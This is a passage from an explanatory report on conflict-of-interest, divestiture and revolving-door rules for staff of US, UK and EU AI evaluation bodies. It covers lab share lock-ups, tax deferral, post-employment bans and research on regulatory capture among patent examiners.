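| 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | About 1.7 billion |

The first batch was also capped at 10% of that group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Under securities law, holders of stock issued before a listing can also generally sell it to the public only if the company registers it or an exemption applies, according to Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, a law firm's template for this part of a prospectus.

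An Anthropic engineer who joined CAISI in December 2026 would own publicly traded shares but be unable to sell most of them for several months. Because the shares would be listed, she could use the exemption for small holdings, but at $102 a share its $15,000 limit covers only about 147 shares. In Britain, her department could tell her to sell, but she would be unable to do so until her lock-up ended in spring. Her position would still be much better than a year earlier, when she would not have known when she could sell.

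Former OpenAI staff have no such date yet. OpenAI had filed confidentially for an IPO by June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By 1 December, it had delayed the listing until the first half of 2027 and was seeking to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion or more it wanted in September, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported. If its lock-up resembles Anthropic's, some former employees won't be able to sell freely until late 2027.

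### The certificate of divestiture

Selling lab shares can mean a large capital gains tax bill. Section 1043 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets executive-branch employees defer that tax when they sell to resolve a conflict of interest, if they first get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. Their spouses and minor or dependent children can also defer it. Special government employees, such as part-time advisers, cannot.

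To get a certificate of divestiture, the employee must commit to selling and apply through her agency's ethics officer, who has to explain why the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with the conflict rules. Only someone who already works for the government qualifies, and the ethics office cannot issue a certificate for a sale that has already happened. An engineer who sells all her holdings the week before she starts at CAISI therefore gets no tax deferral, but she could get the full deferral if she started first, stayed out of the affected tests and sold once the certificate arrived. A recruiter who doesn't know this could easily leave a new hire with a six-figure tax bill.

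Within 60 days of the sale, the employee has to put the proceeds into US government bonds or approved diversified funds. If she sells for $2 million and spends $500,000 of it on a house, she owes tax on $500,000 of her gain straight away. She pays tax on the rest of the gain when she sells the new investment.

The deferral covers only capital gains. When restricted stock units turn into shares, the tax authorities treat the value of those shares as wages. They treat the profit from exercising most kinds of option the same way, so a certificate does not defer the tax on either. Employees normally lose the favourable tax treatment of incentive stock options if they sell the shares too early, but a sale under a certificate counts as meeting the required holding period.

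Britain appears to have no equivalent relief, so an AISI researcher who sells on her department's instructions would owe capital gains tax as usual.

### Selling $2 million of shares

Suppose an engineer joins CAISI with $2 million of vested shares that she can legally sell. She acquired them early, for tax purposes at a cost of $200,000, so her gain is $1.8 million. At the top federal rate for long-term gains, 23.8% including the surcharge on investment income, the tax is about $428,000. (The true figure would be slightly lower because part of the gain falls in a lower band, and state tax might come on top.)

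Without a certificate, she has about $1.57 million left to invest. With one, she puts the whole $2 million into a diversified fund and owes no tax yet. If the fund grows by 6% a year and she sells it after ten years, she ends up with about $2.78 million after tax, compared with $2.52 million if she had paid the tax at the start. The certificate is therefore worth roughly $260,000 to her after ten years, well short of the $428,000 in tax it defers. It would be worth far less to an employee whose $2 million came from stock units that turned into shares at $1.6 million, because that employee has already paid income tax on the $1.6 million and would owe only about $95,000 on the remaining gain.

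A certificate does not compensate her if the share price rises after the sale. If the price triples, the shares she sold for $2 million would be worth $6 million, and she would have missed a $4 million gain before tax. The table shows what she would have after paying all the tax, assuming the fund's price does not change.

| Lab's share price after she joins | If she kept the shares | If she sold on joining |
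|---|---|---|
| Triples | $4.62 million | $1.57 million |
| Stays the same | $1.57 million | $1.57 million |
| Halves | $0.81 million | $1.57 million |

It is plausible that a company's value could triple after an employee sells. Anthropic discussed a $350 billion valuation in February 2026 and listed nine months later at about three times that value. An employee who sold at the earlier valuation would have missed that rise, though any new shares issued in between would make the gain per share smaller.

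The missed $4 million is less clearly a cost of the conflict rules. She gets the market price when she sells, and the shares could as easily have fallen afterward. Anthropic's did fall at first, and someone with $2 million of its stock at the opening price had lost more than $400,000 by the close on 23 November. Most financial advisers would tell an engineer with nearly all her savings in one company to sell some of her shares anyway, and the certificate lets her defer the tax when she does.

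That argument will not persuade everyone at a frontier lab. Many people there expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and presumably think share prices don't yet reflect that. To them, selling now means giving up most of what they expect their shares to be worth. They may be wrong, but they will decide whether to apply based on that belief. The belief also makes the conflict of interest worse, because an evaluator who expects her shares to triple has a larger stake in her old lab's success than their current price suggests.

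### Keeping, donating or promising to donate

The engineer gives up no money if she keeps the shares and stays out of the affected tests. But with a holding this size, the agency may lose her help on most frontier models. She might also find the job less interesting than the one she applied for, which matters if interesting work was the main thing the government had to offer her.

Donating the shares removes the financial interest as completely as selling them. The donor pays no capital gains tax and can deduct the gift from her taxable income, but on a government salary much of the deduction would go unused. US law generally limits the deduction for appreciated shares to 30% of income a year and lets donors carry the unused part forward for five more years. On $195,000 a year, she could deduct about $350,000 of a $2 million gift over those six years. She could deduct more by giving in a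 year when she still has a lab income, if her lock-up permits it.

Giving shares to charity can also leave an evaluator with a weaker interest in their value. If she becomes a trustee of the charity and it keeps the shares, section 208 treats the charity's financial interest as hers. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account they no longer own but whose grants they can recommend. An evaluator who hopes her fund will pay for malaria nets may still want its Anthropic shares to do well, even though she won't receive any of the money. Section 208 probably doesn't cover that interest, but an ethics officer could consider it under the impartiality rule.

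A promise to donate is different because the person who made it still owns the shares. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the terms allow them to change their minds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, adds that the timing, amounts and recipients are still undecided. If one of the founders joined CAISI, the pledge would make no difference under section 208, which has no exception for people who intend to donate their shares.

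The company's staff have their own donation programme, which is more relevant to future evaluators. About half of employees take part, according to Faisal, and Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. At the higher rate, a researcher who pledges $500,000 of stock directs $2 million to charity, all of it in Anthropic shares until someone sells them. An ethics officer would need to know whether the researcher's pledge is binding, whether the shares have left her name, and whether the match depends on anything she does after leaving, and her disclosure form probably wouldn't include all of that.

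### Pay, and what is known about recruitment

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and most US federal technical staff also earn less than $200,000. Suppose a lab would pay the same person $2 million a year, the low end of the "multimillion-dollar" packages that The Star says many AISI staff turned down. Two years in government would cost her about $3.6 million in pre-tax pay. Having to sell $2 million of shares, with the tax deferred, looks minor by comparison unless the share price soars. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would cover only five such packages.

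For someone who joined a lab early and has $20 million of vested stock, the pay gap matters less, because she can live on a government salary indefinitely. The main financial obstacle is the requirement to sell. People in her position have long experience and sometimes senior posts, so an evaluation body would particularly want them. Even an investor can find selling hard. Hogarth, who sold at a fixed price, told The New York Times (republished in The Star) that it "wasn't a trivial decision at all", and mentioned a mortgage.

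Divestment rules don't affect people who have never worked at a lab. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard, and was 25 when The New York Times interviewed him. An institute that hires people this early in their careers avoids most conflicts of interest over shares. It also gives up the inside knowledge that makes former lab staff useful, and it may struggle to keep its recruits once labs try to hire them.

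None of this shows how many people the rules deter. The Star calls recruiting "a challenge" for AISI, but its evidence comes from people who took the job, not from those who looked at the terms and stayed at a lab. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many candidates turn down offers or why, and no study seems to have asked lab employees whether they would sell their shares to work for a government. At CAISI, a shortage of money may affect recruiting more than any ethics rule. Goldman cites a think tank's finding that CAISI lacks appropriate funding, and a 2024 Washington Post investigation that found its parent agency, NIST, understaffed in key areas of technology because of tight budgets.

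The closest comparison may be the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. New rules in 2005 banned its staff from consulting for drug companies and would have made many of them sell drug and biotech shares. After scientists protested, the government narrowed the share rule to apply mainly to senior staff. In a survey the following year, roughly four in ten of the agency's research scientists said they were looking for other jobs, or thinking about it, because of the ethics rules. The survey is evidence that such rules can hurt morale, but it is weaker evidence that they make people leave, because it is easy to say one might leave and the answers covered the consulting ban as well as the limits on shares.

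The evidence on pay is better. In a 2011 experiment with a Mexican government programme that was hiring community workers, the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi randomly varied the advertised salary between recruitment sites. The higher salary, about a third above the lower one, attracted applicants who were more capable and no less motivated by public service. That undercuts the idea that low pay usefully filters out the greedy. But those were ordinary public jobs, and a rise of a third would barely narrow the pay gap between AISI and a frontier lab.

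The evidence suggests that divestment deters some recruits, and that lower government pay and the loss of unvested equity deter many more. There is too little evidence to estimate the size of either group.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall. Accounts differ on what happened, including whether Burns ever held the job.

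The department says Burns was still being onboarded when it selected someone else. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. An earlier version of that story said Burns would leave CAISI. Goldman instead says Burns was dismissed after a few days on the job, and that unnamed administration officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* is the most specific about the motive, reporting that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic.

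These explanations are compatible, since officials who learned of an appointment late might well have objected to it because of where the appointee had worked. The administration and Anthropic were in open conflict at the time. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Goldman adds that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including CAISI's first director, may have soured relations further. The department has not said publicly that Anthropic was the reason.

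There is also a report that Burns gave up Anthropic equity to take the post, but neither Burns nor the department appears to have confirmed it, and neither Mitchell nor Goldman mentions it. The report also doesn't specify whether the equity was vested. Anyone who resigns forfeits unvested stock, but giving up vested shares would be a real sacrifice for the job.

If the report is true and the ties were the reason, Burns had dealt with her financial conflict and lost the job anyway. Selling shares stops an official from profiting when a company does well, but it doesn't change where she used to work or who her friends are, and it gives a suspicious minister little reason to think her sympathies have changed. The suspicion in this case may also have had little to do with model tests. An administration in a public fight with a company could reasonably hesitate to put one of that company's recent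 employees in charge of a sensitive office, even if it trusted them to report test results honestly.

Divestment probably reassures people worried about money but does little for those who distrust the company itself. One disputed case isn't enough to show that it generally fails to reassure people. Hogarth sold an Anthropic stake and has chaired AISI under successive prime ministers, though no British government has had a comparable fight with the company.

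The case may have deterred potential recruits more than any rule on shares. A lab researcher who resigns to join CAISI loses her unvested stock when she leaves. If the government reverses its decision four days later, she has no claim to that stock, and any shares she has already sold could cost far more to replace.

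## What may an evaluator do after leaving for an AI lab?

In the United States, an evaluator can usually start at a lab the day after she leaves the government, even if she tested its model the month before. Federal law limits what she may say to officials afterwards but mostly doesn't restrict taking the job. Congress has imposed a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners joining banks they supervised, but no such ban covers people who test AI models. At AISI, an evaluator needs her department's approval before she accepts a lab's offer. At the AI Office, she has to notify the Commission, which can forbid the move for up to two years.

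To compare the three systems, suppose a mid-level evaluator who supervises nobody has just spent a month attacking the safeguards on a lab's unreleased model. A recruiter from that lab then writes to her.

### When the recruiter writes

If she works for CAISI and ignores the message or declines, nothing changes. Under the executive branch's conduct standards, she starts "seeking employment" when she gives any answer other than a refusal. Replying "Let's talk once the report is out" counts, because postponing a conversation is not refusing it. From then on, she must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect the lab's finances.

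Section 208 also applies once job negotiations begin. Any discussion aimed at reaching an agreement counts as negotiation, even if no one has mentioned a salary. *Revolving Doors*, a law school text from Open Casebook, describes these rules as an attempt to regulate the pull of private-sector jobs, which the law cannot prohibit.

She finished the test before the message arrived, so the rules don't apply to it. But if the report is still in draft, she can't edit the findings, answer the lab's objections or check whether its fix works. She might also have to stop working on tests of rival models, just as a shareholder in the lab might. She can normally resume this work if she or the lab ends the talks. If she only sent the lab her CV and heard nothing, the restriction ends after two months.

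A CAISI director who files the public disclosure form must notify the agency's ethics office in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations. The mid-level evaluator has no such deadline, but she should tell whoever assigns her work that she has to recuse herself.

An AISI evaluator approached by a lab about a job would have to declare the approach as a new interest, and her department could change her duties until she left. The science department similarly restricted Liam Wilkinson, its Head of AI Incubation, when he left for the Tony Blair Institute in spring 2026. According to DSIT (2026), Wilkinson had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve the institute until leaving Crown service. At the AI Office, a job offer from a lab is a personal interest under Article 11a, so an evaluator assigned to that lab's model must report it.

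### What US law restricts after she leaves

Section 207 of title 18 governs the contacts that former federal employees have with the government. The permanent ban is the part most likely to affect a mid-level evaluator. Under the statutory text published by GovInfo, she commits an offence if she knowingly communicates with federal officials, or appears before them, under these conditions:

- she intends to influence them
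- she acts on behalf of someone else, such as her new employer
- the contact concerns a particular matter that involved specific parties, and in which the government is a party or has a direct and substantial interest
- she took part in that matter personally and substantially as an employee.

She therefore may not call CAISI to argue that her old finding was too harsh, or assure the Pentagon on the lab's behalf that her test showed the model was safe. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment*, a guide for staff of a federal water agency, explains that the ban covers "any Federal agency, not just your bureau". The ban does not cover Congress. The maximum prison terms are the same as for section 208.

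The ban still lets a former evaluator advise the lab behind the scenes. She can tell the lab's lawyers which of her findings are weakest, help them write a letter to CAISI and suggest who should receive it, provided that she doesn't disclose confidential information. She can't sign the letter or arrange for officials to learn that the arguments are hers. Under the Office of Government Ethics' regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, the ban applies only to communications and appearances by the former employee, so it doesn't cover drafting for a colleague.

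It is harder to tell whether the lab's next model is the same matter as the one she tested. Ethics officers consider whether two matters share basic facts, parties, issues and confidential information, and how much time has passed. A patched version of the old model would probably be the same matter, but a model that the lab trains from scratch two years later would probably be a new one, so she could present the lab's case to CAISI herself. If CAISI tests the old and new models under one agreement that she helped negotiate, the ban could last as long as the agreement.

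General policy falls outside the ban because it doesn't involve specific parties. A former evaluator could lobby the White House about its testing framework in her first week at the lab, even if she had helped write it.

### The exception for technical information

Section 207 has an exception for communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if the former employee follows procedures the agency accepts. An agency head can also certify that a former employee has outstanding technical qualifications and that their participation would serve the national interest, but must publish the certification in the Federal Register.

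This exception could cover much of what labs and government evaluators discuss. A former CAISI evaluator could explain to her old colleagues how a filter detects dangerous requests, or show them why an attack no longer works. The regulation appears to allow this even when the lab is seeking a favourable decision. She could also mention cost or risk if officials need that to understand the technical point. But the exception doesn't cover legal or economic arguments, so she couldn't argue that export controls would be unlawful or bad for American industry.

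The exception is reasonable because CAISI would learn less if the one person at the lab who understood both sides could not speak to it. But the exception also makes the permanent ban weaker for evaluators than for most officials, because a technical explanation from a trusted former colleague may influence a test result more than any lobbying would.

### A CAISI director who joins a lab

The permanent ban applies to a director for every test he personally worked on or actively supervised. Two more bans may also apply. The two-year ban, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2)* (2021), covers matters that were pending under the former official's responsibility during his last year in government, whether or not he took part in them. A director is responsible for all of his staff's tests, so for two years he can't contact federal officials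 on the lab's behalf about such a test of its model, even if he never read the report.

"Senior" employees also face a one-year ban. For most staff, senior status depends on basic pay, with a threshold a little under $200,000. A CAISI director's pay could fall on either side of it. If his pay is above it, he can't contact his old department on the lab's behalf to seek official action on any matter, including one that arose after he left. He can still lobby the White House on new matters. The ethics office can treat parts of a department as separate agencies for this purpose. If it treats NIST separately, the ban might not stop the director from contacting the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls.

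In his second year at the lab, he can again contact NIST about new models, but the two-year ban still covers the tests his staff ran. Nothing changes for the mid-level evaluator, because only the permanent ban applies to her.

### When a government purchase is involved

The Procurement Integrity Act comes closest to banning an evaluator from taking the job. An official who works on a federal purchase above $350,000 (the threshold since October 2025) must promptly report any contact with a bidder about a job. She must then either turn down the job or stop working on the purchase.

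Officials who had certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million, such as programme manager or head of the team that assessed the technical merits of the bids, can't accept pay from the winning contractor for a year. A division or affiliate of the contractor can still hire them if it doesn't make the same or similar products.

Most evaluators will never trigger this rule, because CAISI's testing agreements with labs are voluntary and probably don't count as purchases. An evaluator who only tested a lab's model could start working there immediately. But if the Defense Department borrows a CAISI evaluator to lead the technical assessment for a $200 million AI contract, she can't take a salary or consulting fees from the winning lab for a year.

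### Britain requires approval first

The UK's Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants who leave for outside jobs. The rules apply for two years after departure to senior civil servants and for one year to staff below that level, who probably include most AISI researchers. In exceptional cases, departments can extend the one-year period to two years for particular posts.

The mid-level evaluator has to apply if she meets any one of seven conditions. She meets one because she had official dealings with the lab in her last two years of service, and she probably meets another because she saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Her line manager normally countersigns the application before the department decides. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, so the department that writes the rules would also decide her case.

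She must not sign a contract with the lab, or announce the job, until she has the decision. The department can approve the move outright, impose conditions or make her wait. It can continue to pay her while she waits if it has no other work for her. It can also advise her that the job is unsuitable.

The UK government's guidance gives reasons for both a strict and a lenient decision. It says that conditions or a delay can't always remove the risk when someone has seen commercially sensitive information, as an evaluator has after attacking several labs' unreleased models. People are also expected not to work in a sector for which they had regulatory or commercial responsibility. But AISI has no regulatory powers, and returning to a former profession counts in an applicant's favour. An engineer who came from a lab would therefore have a better case than a career official, although she may know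 better how a lab could use what she has learned.

The most likely result is approval with conditions, perhaps including a wait of a few months, but AISI has published no case that would confirm this. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, provides one model for a condition. It allowed Simon Constantine, a legal director, to join the football regulator the day after leaving, but barred Constantine for two years from working on matters handled at the CMA without its consent (CMA, 2026). A similar condition could keep an AISI evaluator from working on the lab's response to her own report.

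When the year ends, the rules stop applying to her, though her duty of confidentiality continues. In her second year at the lab, she could ask AISI to reconsider the test she ran, which her American counterpart could never do.

The procedure for a departing director depends on grade. In the civil service, "director" usually means the second-lowest of the senior grades. A director at that level applies under the same seven conditions, and the department decides and publishes a summary. An official one grade higher, or a permanent secretary, must apply for every outside job. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the civil service, advises on those applications, and the prime minister normally decides. As a general principle, these officials can't lobby the government for their new employer for two years. Permanent secretaries must also wait at least three months before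 starting the new job.

### Can Britain enforce its conditions?

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that ACOBA's former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "dead in the water, next to useless". The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those of former ministers.

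The Commission also began checking how departments handle more junior staff, which could affect AISI evaluators more than the change for senior staff. Its first audit covered 20 departments (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). The Commission published the audit in September 2026 and recommendations for modernising the senior rules in November.

ACOBA's successors gained no power to punish anyone when it closed. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that ACOBA could only record a breach and send the facts to Cabinet Office ministers. In one of its last cases, Professor Monks, a senior scientist at the energy department, applied in June 2025 to work with the Henry Royce Institute. The institute announced the appointment in July, and ACOBA (2025) published a letter to the department about a breach of the rules. ACOBA's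 interim chair had complained that the process "relies entirely on the cooperation of applicants", according to Civil Service World's *Former Tory minister rapped for ‘unambiguous’ breach of post-government employment rules*.

The government says the rules form part of a civil servant's contract. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* agreed that this makes them legally binding, so in principle a department could take a former evaluator to court. But English courts enforce limits on someone's later work only if they are reasonable, and the department would first have to discover the breach. In Public Finance's *Whitehall missing rules on private sector appointments, NAO finds*, the campaigner Duncan Hames complained of "no monitoring of compliance with conditions".

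In 2023, the Cabinet Office's *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government* set out the government's plan to put clearer terms into contracts. The Institute for Government found no statement from the present government on whether it had done this. In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public standards watchdog, recommended that the Cabinet Office explore sanctions for breaches, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026).

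For now, the main pressure on a former AISI evaluator comes from reputation. Her department has to tell the lab about any conditions, and the lab has some reason to respect them as long as it wants to stay on good terms with AISI.

### The EU can forbid the job

Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations requires an evaluator to notify the Commission of any job, paid or unpaid, that she intends to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to her work in her last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or impose conditions. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, she can treat the job as approved.

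Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EU Staff Regulations adopted* (2013) lists typical conditions, including bans on contacting former colleagues and on working on former files. The campaign group said an outright ban on the new job was for extreme cases. If the Commission applied the typical conditions to this evaluator, she could join the lab's safety team but not take part in its dealings with the AI Office over the model she tested. These restrictions could continue through her second year at the lab.

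The AI Office has a stronger reason than CAISI or AISI to refuse to let an evaluator join a lab, because the Commission can fine the lab. If an evaluator's test became evidence in a case against a lab, and that lab hired her the next month, it would gain someone who knew how the Commission had built the case. Even if she revealed nothing, other companies might suspect that she had been lenient with her future employer.

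However, EU law treats the right to work as fundamental. The European Ombudsman has stressed that any restriction must be necessary for a legitimate public interest and proportionate to it. The Ombudsman also wants the Commission to consider what kind of contract the person had, which matters for the AI Office because it hired technical specialists on contracts. A two-year ban would be hard to justify for an engineer whose contract had run out and whose skills are worth most at a handful of companies. The Commission would probably approve her move to a lab with restrictions unless she had worked on an open enforcement case.

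The procedure also depends on officials waiting for the Commission's decision. Aura Salla, a Commission official, notified the Commission on 31 March 2020 of plans to become Facebook's head lobbyist in Brussels. Salla announced the job on 6 May, before the Commission had finished its assessment, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020). Senior Commission officials congratulated Salla, including some from DG CNECT, the department that regulates social media platforms and now houses the AI Office.

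The head of the AI Office would almost certainly count as a senior official and face a further limit. In principle, the Commission must ban former senior officials for 12 months from lobbying its staff for their new employers or clients, but only on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service (European Commission, 2022). If a former head of the Office joined a frontier lab, the ban would cover most of what the lab wants to discuss with the Office.

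The Commission also has to publish an annual list of the senior cases it has assessed. Publication helps with enforcement because serving staff can find out that a former director shouldn't be lobbying them. It doesn't cover the mid-level evaluator. If she breaks her conditions, the Commission can open disciplinary proceedings even though she has left. It can cut a former official's pension for a time, but that threat means little to an engineer in her thirties with a lab salary. (Members of the scientific panel aren't staff, so Article 16 does not apply to them.)

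### Keeping secrets at the new job

A lab may value an evaluator's knowledge of hidden test questions and rivals' safeguards more than her contacts in government. Limits on lobbying don't protect that knowledge, because she can use it without speaking to an official.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without authority. The Act is worded to cover current officers and employees, so it is doubtful that it applies to disclosures an evaluator makes after leaving. But ordinary trade-secret law still applies to her, and if she uses a rival lab's secrets, that lab could sue both her and her new employer. Any confidentiality agreement she signed would normally still bind her, and her duties to protect classified information continue after she leaves.

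British civil servants must keep privileged information confidential after they leave, with no time limit. The Civil Service Commission (2025) warns applicants that the Official Secrets Act and other duties may apply alongside its advice. The Act mainly covers harmful disclosures in areas such as defence, security and intelligence. It could cover a method for getting a model to help with a nerve agent, but probably not the launch date of a rival's chatbot. The government or the rival could still sue over disclosure of the launch date under the general law of confidence.

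EU staff have a similar lifelong duty under Article 17 of the Staff Regulations, except for information that is already public. The EU treaties add a duty of professional secrecy, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

All of these duties are difficult to apply when confidential information is hard to distinguish from expertise. Suppose a lab asks a former evaluator which of three attacks its engineers should defend against first. She picks the second because she saw it defeat a competitor's model in her government job. She hasn't named the competitor or copied a file, and she might have picked that attack anyway. The UK guidance allows former officials to use "skills and experience" but not privileged information, and she may honestly not know which she used.

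A delay before an evaluator starts at a lab does little to protect hidden test questions if the government keeps using them. The lab could keep her away from training data and from preparations for any government test she helped design. None of the three systems automatically requires this, but a UK department or the Commission could make it a condition of approval.

### Who has moved to a lab?

The clearest documented move from an evaluation body to a frontier lab is Elizabeth Kelly's. Kelly, an economic adviser to President Biden, became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024, TIME reported. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left on 5 February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to lead its work on beneficial deployments, which is meant to spread the gains from AI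 to everyone, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*.

The US system doesn't issue conditions for individual moves, so none were published for this one. Section 207 applies automatically. If Kelly personally worked on the testing agreement with Anthropic, as seems likely for a director, the permanent ban prevents Kelly from representing the company to federal officials about that agreement. The two-year ban on other matters under the director's responsibility runs until February 2027. If Kelly's pay was high enough to count as senior, the one-year ban ended in February 2026. A job in beneficial deployments may rarely require the contacts that these rules restrict.

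Two other people have taken roles connected to labs after advising evaluation bodies. Matt Clifford, who joined AISI's advisory board in 2023, took the Anthropic job that led to the ARIA dispute. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board with a published promise to recuse himself. Section 207 would apply if he has since left CAISI.

Former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government created AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on the appointment is the most prominent published British decision on a move to a frontier lab, although Sunak never tested models. The committee considered his decisions in office and the information and influence that a former prime minister might offer the company. Sunak was also subject to the ministerial code's two-year ban on lobbying the government.

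All four held prominent positions, which is probably why their moves are on record. CAISI doesn't appear to publish where its staff go. British departments publish decisions only for the Senior Civil Service and above, and the Commission's list covers only senior officials. Mid-level evaluators could join labs without appearing in any of these records, so outsiders can't tell how common the move is or what conditions usually apply.

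### The three systems compared

The table follows the mid-level evaluator and her director from the first message to the end of their restrictions.

| | US: CAISI | UK: AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| During job talks | Stay out of matters that affect the lab; section 208 applies once negotiations begin | Declare the approach; the department can change her duties | Report the conflict; the Commission can reassign the work |
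| Permission to take the job | Not required | Required before she accepts | She must notify the Commission, which has 30 working days to object |
| Longest wait before starting | None, or one year under the procurement rule | Normally up to one year for the evaluator and two for a director | Two years |
| Evaluator's later contacts with government | Permanent ban on representing the lab over tests she worked on | Any limits the department sets, normally for one year | Any limits the Commission sets, for up to two years |
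| Extra limits on a director | Two years on tests by staff; one year on any matter before the old department, if pay is high enough | Conditions can last two years; the top grades face a two-year lobbying ban | 12-month ban on lobbying the Commission about former responsibilities |
| Technical discussions with former colleagues | Allowed under accepted procedures | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions |
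| Confidentiality | Trade-secret law, signed agreements and secrecy law | Lifelong duty; the Official Secrets Act covers some information | Lifelong duty under the Staff Regulations and EU treaties |
| What the public can see | No routine record of moves | Decisions for senior grades | Annual list of senior cases |
| Penalty for breaking the job rules | Up to five years in prison | Publicity, and possibly a contract claim | Disciplinary action, including temporary pension cuts |

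## Does the revolving door bias regulators in other fields?

The rules on shares, old jobs and new jobs all assume that such ties can affect an official's work. AI evaluation is too new for there to be much data on this, but economists have studied patent examiners, credit-rating analysts, government lawyers and bank supervisors. In some of these jobs, they found favouritism towards future employers. In others, the people who left for industry had been tougher or more accurate than their colleagues. Sometimes the same people showed both patterns. Far less research covers people who move from industry into government, the move most relevant to evaluators recruited from frontier labs.

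### Four explanations and what they predict

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between a public body and the industry it deals with. The usual worry is that officials trade favours for future jobs, which economists call "quid pro quo", "rent seeking" or "capture". De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that the two sides don't need to agree on anything, because an official can see how companies have treated lenient officials in the past. There may therefore be no evidence for a whistleblower to reveal. If officials do trade favours for jobs, they should be lenient towards the company that later hires them, especially when that company is recruiting.

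A second explanation predicts almost the opposite. If companies want people who know the rules and can spot problems, an official's best way to get hired is to build a record of tough, accurate work. Officials who leave for industry should then have better records than those who stay. In a variant called "regulatory schooling", officials gain from complicated rules because companies will pay for someone who understands them. The harm would then come from needless complexity rather than leniency.

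A shared outlook and friendships with people in industry could bias officials even if they don't want a new job. If so, officials recruited from industry would be more lenient than others, and officials would be more lenient towards companies that employ many of their former colleagues.

Industry experience could also make people better at the work, because they know where companies hide problems. If so, recruits from industry should be tougher or more accurate than other staff.

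These explanations can all be true at once. An analyst may rate nearly every company carefully but be generous to the one she hopes to join, and her average record would still look excellent. Comparing only averages would miss this favouritism, so the most informative studies look at how officials treated their future employers.

### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether an invention gets a patent and how much the patent covers. Law firms file most applications on behalf of inventors, and they like to hire former examiners, usually at much higher pay. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million decisions made between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners who made them and the firms those examiners later joined. The office granted 63% of the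 applications. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them.

That gap alone doesn't prove favouritism. A firm may hire the examiner who knows its work best, and she may have approved its applications on their merits. The study rules out this explanation in several steps.

The patent office sends each application to a small specialist unit (one handles the mechanical parts of disk drives, for example), which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random. An examiner therefore can't pick out easy applications from a firm she likes.

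The next step is to allow for examiners who are generally lenient and firms that generally file good applications. In simplified form, the study estimates this equation:

chance of a grant = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + β × (1 if the firm later hires the examiner, 0 if not)

Suppose an examiner's grant rate is 5 points above the office's average of 63%, and a law firm's success rate is 4 points above it. She would be expected to grant about 72% of that firm's applications. If she grants 80%, the extra 8 points are specific to that examiner and firm, and β measures this difference. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated β at about 8.5 points.

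The firm might still have hired the examiner because she understood its work unusually well. So the study drops that firm's applications and looks at nearby firms, on the theory that someone who takes a job in central Chicago probably considered other firms there. Examiners' grant rates were about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, and about 2 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Those firms never hired the examiners, so a good match between examiner and employer can't explain the difference.

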